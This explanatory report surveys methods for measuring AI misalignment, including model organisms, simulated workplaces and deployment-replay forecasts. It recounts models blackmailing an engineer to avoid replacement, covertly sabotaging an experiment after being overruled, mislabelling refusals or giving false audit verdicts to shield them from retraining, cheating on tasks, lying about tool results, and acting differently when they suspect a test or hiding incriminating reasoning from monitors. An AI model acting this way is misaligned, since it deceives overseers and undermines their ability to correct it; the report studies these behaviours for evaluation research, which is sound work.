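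The behaviour also varies with the task people give the model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) shows that changing the subject of a prompt usually matters less than changing the task. For instance, models trained on bad tutoring misbehaved much more on tutoring prompts than models trained on bad critiques did, whatever the subject. A company should therefore be cautious about applying a misbehaviour rate measured on requests for advice to an agent that edits software.

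A flaw that appears after one stage of training may disappear in a later one. Tice and colleagues trained models on fictional documents about AI systems that behave badly, and found that the models then chose bad actions more often. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated the experiment in an imitation of the company's training process for models similar to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of a network on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving badly and another on 230,000 about AI systems behaving well, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through the same training in reasoning, mathematics and programming, but not safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

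On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour did best, the untouched copy came next, and the copy trained on bad behaviour did worst, as expected, though the differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found. On all but two of the more varied chat tests, however, the two trained copies had similar scores, and both always did at least as well as the untouched copy. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tests, which included impossible programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

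In the chat tests, the copy trained on stories about treacherous AI systems behaved better than the untouched copy, but the copy trained on stories about good behaviour improved by a similar amount. Without this third copy, the results would have suggested that stories about treachery in particular make models behave better. The researchers instead suspect that any documents on the subject make alignment more salient to the model. They acknowledge that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, but they did not check this.

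This negative result covers only one set of documents and one model size, and more data or a different mixture might have had a lasting effect. But it weakens the case that training on documents about misbehaving AI systems will make a frontier agent misbehave. It also shows why researchers need to put a natural organism through the later stages of training before using it as evidence about a finished model.

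### A checklist for the disloyal agent

Researchers who want to use a disloyal organism as evidence about the company's coding agent should do at least four things:

- State the type. If the organism is a worst case, they should explain why its loyalty is at least as hard to find as a real one would be, for the particular method they are testing. If it is a constructed organism, they shouldn't present its existence as evidence that ordinary training makes agents disloyal.
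- Compare it with the untouched base model, and with a copy that has had the same amount of training on harmless data. They should check its general abilities and look for leaked training text. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends judging organisms by several criteria at once, including how natural their activations and written reasoning are.
- Vary the training method while keeping the loyalty equally strong, and report how often each organism shows it. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including distilled students, which are cheap to make and hard to interpret.
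- Look for convergence across independent constructions, with different base networks, different kinds of data and, if possible, different research teams. Ten disloyal agents made by one recipe are little better than one. If agents made in very different ways all favour the supplier more when no human will review the code, the company has a specific prediction to test on its own agent.

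## Testing the real system in a simulated situation

The company with the coding agent can also test the agent itself in a simulated environment. The company then doesn't need to show that a model organism resembles the agent, but the agent may behave differently in the test than it would at work.

The company has four options, each closer to real use than the one before. It can ask the agent's language model whether it would delete a failing test. It can describe a case with a deadline and an impossible test, and let the model choose from a list of actions. It can give the agent simulated tools, so the agent would have to issue the delete command itself to remove the test. Or it can put the agent in a copy of a real workplace, with a full set of files, messages from colleagues and unfinished work from last week.

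### Answers about hypothetical cases

Many safety benchmarks consist only of questions. TrustLLM, for example, includes a scenario in which the model is a babysitter and must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal.

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that safety questionnaires lack construct validity as tests of agents, meaning that they don't measure the safety they are supposed to measure. A questionnaire about extraversion has construct validity if people with high scores are more outgoing in daily life. For a safety questionnaire to have it, a bare language model's answers must carry over to agents built on that model, and behaviour in some situations must carry over to the other situations that matter. The paper concentrates on the first assumption, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum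 and Young think researchers have neglected.

They illustrate the difference with a model that is about to be retired. In a questionnaire, the model would read a few sentences explaining this and pointing out that it could secretly copy itself, then answer whether it would. A real agent would have to infer its retirement from a cheerful e-mail about an upgrade, which arrives among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files. Nobody would mention copying as an option. The agent would also act through a series of small commands, each of which might look harmless, and could adjust its plan after seeing each result. Its scaffolding would give it a memory and prompt it to plan, so its internal processing would differ too.

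Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite evidence that these differences matter. Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, so some of their answers about the same situation must be wrong. Like the Singapore Consensus, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that agents comply with harmful requests more often than chatbots do. They call this evidence preliminary and accept that the question is still open. Their criticism also applies to the method of *Utility Engineering*, but only when someone uses the models' answers to predict what an agent will do.

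### Words and deeds

A questionnaire could still be useful if models that gave better answers also behaved better. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested this for altruism in 24 models. The models rated themselves on 15 statements, then made 17 choices between helping others and serving their own interests. Their average self-rating was 5.65 out of 7, which Andric converts to 77.5%. Since 65.6% of their choices were altruistic, Andric concludes that the models overestimate their altruism.

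This comparison is weak because a self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 isn't a prediction about 77.5% of choices. The correlation between the two measures is more informative, at 0.36 across the 24 models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.66, so the self-ratings may be moderately useful or useless. The behaviour was also measured with another questionnaire, in which the model advised a friend by replying with a single letter.

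*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compares agents' promises with their later conduct. The agents promised strong or absolute compliance in every run, but broke the promise under pressure in 2.9% of runs with the model Gemma, 5.5% with DeepSeek and 6.2% with GLM. Because every agent made the same promise, an operator couldn't use it to tell which ones would break it. The researchers suggest that questions about specific situations might be more revealing, but they didn't test this.

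Agents can also know the right answer and not act on it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models can explain that the players in a coordination game should take turns, and then fail to take turns when they play. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a benchmark that pressures agents to meet performance targets. In up to 93.5% of cases, the models recognised that what they had done was unethical. A questionnaire that tests whether a model knows the rules would not detect this failure.

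### An invented workplace

The best-known test of agents in a simulated workplace is Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment study of June 2025, which covered 16 models. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main experiment, in which an agent with access to a fictional company's e-mails learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

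The obvious objection is that the scenario left the agent almost no alternative. The researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". In a real company, an agent could usually object, ask a manager or suggest a compromise.

This objection rules out using 96% as a forecast. As with deleted tests, the rate in real use also depends on how often the situation arises. If one deployment in a million gave an agent a damaging secret about the person replacing it and no other way to stop the replacement, a rate of 96% would add about one case of blackmail per million deployments. The result is still meaningful, because an agent can always accept failure, and a trustworthy one would have done so. The study showed that widely used models were capable of blackmail and, under these conditions, usually did it.

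### What researchers have tested since

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. How much that means depends on how Anthropic achieved it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a more technical account under the same title. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including the blackmail test, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

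They then trained a model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This worked as well as training on the best imitations of the test, used about one twenty-eighth as much text, and produced a model that also did better in a broader automated audit. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Two models with almost the same score on a test can therefore behave very differently outside it.

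Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it like science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. They also chose models whose pre-training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so the study couldn't have been in those models' pre-training data. It may be in the data for newer models, which is another reason to be careful with their perfect scores.

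A year after the original study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in situations that left them more choice. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI company objects to an experiment, and the project leader overrules it. The agent could refuse openly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined.

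In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label conversations in which an AI system had refused an order. They told the models that the correct label, "non-compliant", would be used to train such refusals away, and explicitly allowed them to decline to give a label. Several Claude models still gave the false label "compliant", at rates from 4.4% for Claude Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate fell to 3.3% or less when the researchers said instead that the "compliant" label would be used to train refusals away. A forced choice can't explain this result, because the models could have declined.

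These rates aren't forecasts either. Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenarios until particular models failed, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody had tailored a scenario to it. With 20 runs per model, a model that never failed could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

### How suspicion biases a rate

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If this recognition changes the model's behaviour, the test gives the wrong rate for ordinary use. Let s be the share of runs in which an agent suspects a test, a the rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and b the rate in the others. The overall rate is

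sa + (1 − s)b

Suppose the coding agent suspects it is being tested in 40% of test runs, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 10% of the rest. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%. If it suspects a test in only 2% of real sessions, the true rate is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 10%, or about 9.8%.

This correction assumes that suspicion, not the task, causes the difference in behaviour. Suppose that suspicion has no effect, but the simple tasks in the test contain unconvincing files. The agent is suspicious during those tasks, but it misbehaves in only 1% of them because they are easy. Customers' simple tasks contain real files and arouse no suspicion, but they are just as easy. If 70% of customers' tasks are simple, the true rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. The test's uncorrected 6.4% is closer to this than the "corrected" 9.8%.

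Suspicion could also make an agent behave worse. If the agent misbehaved in 10% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 1% of the others, the measured rate would be 4.6%, but the true rate would be only about 1.2%. In 12 of its 20 runs at the fictional AI company, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. There is no sign that suspicion restrained it, but there are too few runs to show much.

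Agents also don't always mention their suspicion in their written reasoning. If the agent in the original example mentions it in only half of the runs where it is suspicious, discarding the runs that mention it would raise the measured rate of misbehaviour from 6.4% to 7.75%. That is still well below the 10% rate at which the agent misbehaves when it suspects nothing.

### Changing the suspicion and keeping the task

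To find out whether suspicion causes the difference, researchers have to change only the suspicion. According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers did this with the original blackmail scenario by suppressing the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represents evaluation awareness, and the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

The task was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the increase. But the intervention may also have weakened something else, such as the model's general caution. Researchers could check this by suppressing unrelated activity of similar strength and seeing whether the blackmail rate stays at zero. The 7% applies only to this extreme scenario, so it isn't an estimate for real use.

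*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model whether it was being tested. The model's replies contain a marker more often when the situation looks like an evaluation. The marker became more common when the researchers added a statement that this was an evaluation, and almost disappeared when they said it was not. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can be tested too. The experiment used a model organism, so it is better evidence that researchers can change a model's suspicion than that suspicion changes how frontier systems behave.

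*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that models misbehave in tests because they do what they think the researchers expect. Models trained to be more sycophantic seemed to become better at noticing signs of a test. In GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening internal features linked to sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. If this explanation is right, some tests overstate how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. However, the results don't show how much of the misbehaviour in any particular test comes from sycophancy.

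The blackmail result is good evidence that awareness of being tested can hide misbehaviour in at least one model. The effect may differ in size or direction in another model or scenario, so the company would have to repeat the experiment with its own agent.

### Checking whether a simulation is realistic

Developers can also try to make a test harder to recognise. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built software that simulates a coding agent's working environment inside an AI company. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* compares this simulation with its researchers' own use of Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. The researchers summarised real tasks from their records, reran them in the simulation, and asked models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones.

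The models couldn't do so reliably, which suggests that the environment no longer contained many clues that it was simulated. They could still tell the institute's alignment tests from ordinary sessions, so the remaining clues came from the tasks. Better imitation files would not help if the agent is suspicious of the request itself. Replaying real conversations avoids invented requests, but it can only test situations that users have already produced.

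AISI found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in this environment, though the two newer models often refused to help with some safety research. AISI calls this encouraging initial evidence, but notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success. Another caveat is that the models could recognise the tests when asked, though this does not show whether they did so unprompted while working.

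Human ratings are an easier way to check realism. For *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) wrote and collected 904 scenarios in which a simulated user puts a model under pressure, often over several turns and with simulated tools. Five people rated each of 100 scenarios on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for "overall realism" was 4.10, but this figure includes ratings for clarity and the situation's importance. The scenarios scored 3.86 for plausibility and 3.91 for naturalness. Petrova and Burden attribute the plausibility score partly to deliberate attacks that few users would attempt.

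A high clarity score may count against a scenario, since real requests are often unclear. People's ratings also don't show whether a model would recognise the scenario as a test, because models may notice patterns that people miss.

A convincing simulation can also leave out something that affects the result. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) points out that standard tests of tool use mostly assume requests in English. When users write in Chinese, Hindi or Igbo, agents make more errors, such as filling in a form in the user's language when the software accepts only English. An English-only test would miss these errors even if no agent suspected it was being tested.

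### When a simulated pass meets a real light

Few studies compare the verdicts of a simulator with what happens in the physical world. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, did so for smart homes. They sent the same commands to lights in a simulator and in a real home, where a camera recorded what the lights did. The simulator passed all 240 trials. Whether the real lights passed depended on which property the researchers checked:

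| Property | Real failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| Completion: the change is in place when the system reports that the command is done | 240 |
| Reported state: the home's software shows the right state at the chosen moment | 20 |
| Observable effect: the camera sees the light in the right state at that moment | 42 |
| Settled outcome: the light ends up in the right state | 0 |

In a smaller set of trials, the camera still showed the light on in all five cases where the researchers checked 0.1 seconds after the command to turn it off. A moment later, the light was off in all five. Whether "The agent turned off the light" was true therefore depended on when someone checked, and on whether they checked the software or the lamp.

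Adding a second simulator didn't help, because it agreed with the first on every trial that both could judge and so had the same blind spots. Past failures were a better guide. Zhan and colleagues used them to estimate the risk for each property, and in all 11 later sessions these estimates beat a baseline that ignored differences in risk between properties. But a simple table of how each device had behaved before did even better in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting.

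The prediction results come from one home, and two other sites had no failures on the properties the researchers could check there. The home software at those sites records a change only after the device confirms it. The failure rates therefore shouldn't be applied elsewhere, but it is still important to distinguish between properties. For the coding agent, "it issued no delete command", "its report mentions every test" and "every test still runs in the finished product" are separate properties. A simulation that leaves out some of the customer's software might be right about the agent's commands but wrong about the finished product.

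SimVerity checks whether actions have the same effects outside a simulation. It doesn't show whether an agent would choose the same actions there.

### How reliable alignment assessments are

Before releasing a model, developers combine many tests into an alignment assessment, a judgement of how likely the model is to act against its users' or developer's intentions. People disagree about how much confidence these assessments deserve. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

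In its published work, Anthropic is more confident that its models are getting safer than that they are safe. Kutasov and colleagues say that their changes to training made Claude Opus 4.5 far safer than Claude Opus 4, but that Anthropic's auditing methods can't yet rule out situations in which the model would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. Developers also use evidence from outside simulated workplaces. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, considers how people use the model, what happened with earlier models, what monitoring of its training found, and how well it can keep secrets.

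The tools that score the tests are another source of error. Petrova and Burden used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade other models' replies. Its scores correlated well with people's (0.84), but it seldom agreed with them about which faults a reply contained. Lynch and colleagues found a more serious problem when they asked an AI auditor to test another model and report whether that model had followed orders. When the auditor learned that an honest report would lead to the removal of a refusal, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong verdict in all 10 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, while GPT-5.4 made no such errors. When the consequences were reversed, none of the three gave a wrong verdict in 30 runs altogether. An auditor that shares the values of the model it tests may therefore hide the behaviour that the developer wants to find.

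Searches of past records can be incomplete. For example, Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four known incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor on the same tests avoids some of these problems, because a fault that affects both models equally will partly cancel out. Suspicion may not affect them equally, though. In the earlier example, the agent suspected a test in 40% of runs and the measured rate of misbehaviour was 6.4%. If its successor suspects a test in 90% of runs but is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. Measured misbehaviour would fall by about 70%, although the new agent behaves no better when it doesn't suspect a test. A claim of improvement therefore needs evidence that the new model is no more suspicious than the old one,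 or an experiment that varies suspicion in both models.

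## Forecasting how often misbehaviour will occur after release

Researchers can forecast how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary use by replaying a random sample of real conversations and measuring the share of bad replies. This works because each situation should be about as common in the sample as it is among users. Tests in simulated workplaces can't provide such a forecast, because researchers choose the situations. Williams and colleagues applied the replay method, which they call deployment simulation, to OpenAI's GPT-5 series and compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

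### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in software that resembles the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the AI grader that looks for each kind, and count the replies it flags.
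5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine include lying about what a tool returned, promising to keep working in the background, and reasoning that a conversation is a test. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, so strictly speaking the forecasts are about how often it will flag one.

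The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use of the coding agent Codex, so the forecasts don't cover these.

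Even 200,000 conversations contain few examples of rare behaviour. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 cases per 100,000, or two or three flagged replies in a sample of that size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, puts the limit of the method in these experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages.

### When the forecasts were fixed

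Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler methods. One assumes that every rate stays the same as under the previous model. The other uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reported results on these prompts at each release. To turn these results into a forecast, they fitted a line for each category to the results and real rates of three earlier models.

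The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the measured rates until 21 April, so the team made its final forecasts without knowing the outcome. However, a company deciding in early March whether to release the model would have had only the original forecasts.

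After looking at the results, the team found two mistakes in the comparison methods. One made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. The other, a copying error, gave GPT-5.2's real rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse. The table shows the p-values at each stage. A small value means such a good result for the replay would be unlikely if the two methods were equally accurate.

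| Version | Replay against "nothing changes" | Replay against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The replay therefore outperforms the challenging prompts only with the corrections made after release. Williams and colleagues don't treat the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcome when they made those corrections.

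### Good at directions, no better on average

The replay was much better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Nine categories had results for both methods, giving 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of this size.

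The gap is partly due to extremism. The challenging prompts produced no measurable extremism in any model, so they predicted no change three times, and each counted as a miss. Without that category, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the replay was right in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9 of 14, so neither did much better than chance. Only 4 of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4. The replay got all four right, but Williams and colleagues studied the releases behind the other nine in retrospect.

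Over all 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Yet for GPT-5.4 the replay was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. All three results can be true because they measure different things, as some of the GPT-5.4 rates show:

| Category | Real rate per 100,000 | Replay forecast | Previous model's real rate |
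|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, a factor of almost 150. With such a wide range, a forecast can be wrong by a factor of two or three in every category and still have a high correlation, because it separates rare behaviour from common behaviour. The previous model's rates also do this, so assuming that nothing has changed gives a correlation of about 0.87 across the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, compared with about 0.88 for the replay, based on the published figures. A correlation of 0.91 is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster needs the replay.

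The test against the no-change forecast used a score that gives common behaviour much more weight. If the real rate is q and the forecast is p, the penalty is larger than that of a perfect forecast by about

q ln(q/p) − q + p

If a forecast is half the real rate, q, the penalty is 0.19q. The penalty for forecasting half the real rate is therefore 100 times as large when that rate is 300 per 100,000 as when it is 3. As a result, a few categories determined the outcome of the test. The replay scored much worse on fabricated facts, but better by almost exactly the same amount on lying about tools. Most of the remaining difference came from calculator hacking, and it left the replay with the worse score.

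Williams and colleagues calculated the p-value by reversing the sign of the difference between the methods in every possible combination of categories. Of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, 66% favoured the replay at least as strongly as the real result did. This is no evidence that the replay is better on average, but it doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

The replay can also correctly predict whether a rate will rise or fall even when its estimates of that rate are wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction by comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. For hate, the replayed rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

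This suggests another way to forecast a rate, which is to multiply the old model's real rate by the proportional change between the two replays. For hate, this gives 17.8 × 25.1/14.3 = 31.2, which is closer to 39.0 than the original forecast of 25.1. It would also have improved the forecast for harassment, but worsened those for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing. The method would need testing on new releases before anyone relied on it.

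### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the replay's largest miss for GPT-5.4. The replay predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 cases per 100,000 to 1.7, but the rate more than tripled to 35.2. The no-change forecast of 11.0 was much closer.

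An error like this can come from the replay's software or from the old conversations. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran an additional replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies in conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. The total error is then a product:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate in the additional replay) × (rate in the additional replay / forecast)

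The environment error is the ratio of the real rate to the rate in the additional replay. The model and the source of the conversations are the same for both, so any difference beyond sampling noise must come from the software and tools. The conversation-source error is the ratio of the additional replay's rate to the forecast. The model and software are the same for both, but the additional replay uses conversations from GPT-5.4's users and the forecast uses those from GPT-5.2's. The total error is the product of the two errors, so they can partly cancel. For example, an environment error of 3 and a conversation-source error of 0.5 give a total error of 1.5.

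For calculator hacking, the total error was a factor of 35.2/1.7, or about 21. Williams and colleagues report that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The conversation source can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. The environment was also the main source of the other large errors.

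Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay generated its replies with different software from the real product, which they say they have since corrected. This is encouraging because developers can fix their own software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Developers can also measure the environment error before a release by replaying the current model's conversations, which requires no data from the new model.

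Using more recent conversations might reduce the error that comes from the source conversations. The forecasts for 12 to 26 March used GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December to 31 January. In most categories, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. But OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so the variation may not all come from users.

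After the release of GPT-5.1, when calculator hacking was already known, Williams and colleagues showed that automated searches of the replayed conversations would have found it beforehand. For GPT-5.4, their search of 700,000 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so they predicted that none would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, the conversations should contain about 20 cases, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10. The prediction assumes that the search never misses a behaviour with at least 10 examples. Calculator hacking is limited evidence for this, because it is a single, relatively common behaviour found in retrospect.

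### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one session, and each result can depend on files or services that have since changed. Developers can't recreate all of these results exactly. They also can't safely connect an unreleased agent to live systems, because it might do the damage they want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. The simulator could look at the original session, run commands on a copy of the code from that time, search a database of past tool responses, and read from network services without changing them. To check realism, they showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of the same session and asked which was real. Without these resources, the simulated version passed as real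 in 11.6% of cases. With all of them, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Using this method to replay GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself produced rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real sessions. This shows that the simulated tools work well for a familiar model. If a new model approached a task quite differently, the original session would be less useful for simulating tool responses, so the responses could be less realistic.

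Conversations from real users also contain few signs of a test, so evaluation awareness should distort the results less. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of its real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every type of traditional test.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts of this kind, but their accuracy is harder to check. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. The changes were probably useful. In a replay of GPT-5.5's conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. But to check a forecast, someone has to keep the old measuring procedure until it can be used again after release.

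For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI reported changes between two replays instead of comparing a replay with a real rate. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by about 40%. If nothing had changed, the significance test would still flag up to one in ten categories, and OpenAI didn't correct for testing many categories. The replay also contained no calculator hacking. Given the earlier miss, how much that result shows depends on how well the new software reproduces the browser.

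For agents, the company replayed internal coding sessions with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the replays, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took seriously harmful actions that users wouldn't expect, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. This is only a qualified success for simulated tools because some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol rather than from older models.

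In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relies on that reasoning, some of the fall could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. Williams and colleagues list the same problem as a limit of their own method, because graders often need a model's reasoning to recognise deception.

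### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat contains one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 between volunteers and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The volunteers used the models for free and agreed to publication. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour in 19 categories with the rates in OpenAI's private data.

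Although the conversations were two to three years old, the predicted rates were on average within a factor of about three of the real ones. Individual forecasts could be much worse, with the 95% range extending to a factor of 11. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the models in the original conversations didn't behave this way.

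WildChat was less useful for comparing models. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time. This is better than chance, but someone relying on it to choose between two models would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

The forecasts were worst for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others. This figure can't be on the same scale as the average factor of three. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so errors 37 times larger would have to be at least 37, yet the average for all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only 3.6. The difference may arise because a category with almost no cases in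 one of the two datasets can produce an enormous ratio. A separate statistical measure also showed significantly worse forecasts for these six categories, so the finding that their forecasts were worse is more reliable than the figure of 37.

A plausible reason for the pattern is that most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they rarely give a model the chance to lie about tools. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in Codex, so the study doesn't show how well WildChat would predict the behaviour of a coding agent.

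Outside researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see this reasoning, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a grader needs the reasoning to detect that the model was unsure.

### Two rankings that agree

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool that generates long conversations to test for dangerous behaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings. Of the 55 pairs of these models, 53 were in the same order, and the rank correlation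 was 0.97.

The agreement between the two rankings is surprising because the tests have little in common. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The first is that models that behave well in ordinary conversation may also behave well when much more is at stake, in which case a cheap test on public data would provide some evidence about dangerous behaviour. The second is that Petri's overall score may depend mainly on ordinary faults, such as invented facts or poor judgement about when to refuse. Both rankings would then measure general quality, and neither would provide much evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour.

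Researchers could investigate this by ranking models only on Petri's most serious failures and checking whether the agreement remains. They should also compare models released at about the same time. Newer models tended to do better on both tests, so part of the agreement may only reflect the difference between newer and older models.

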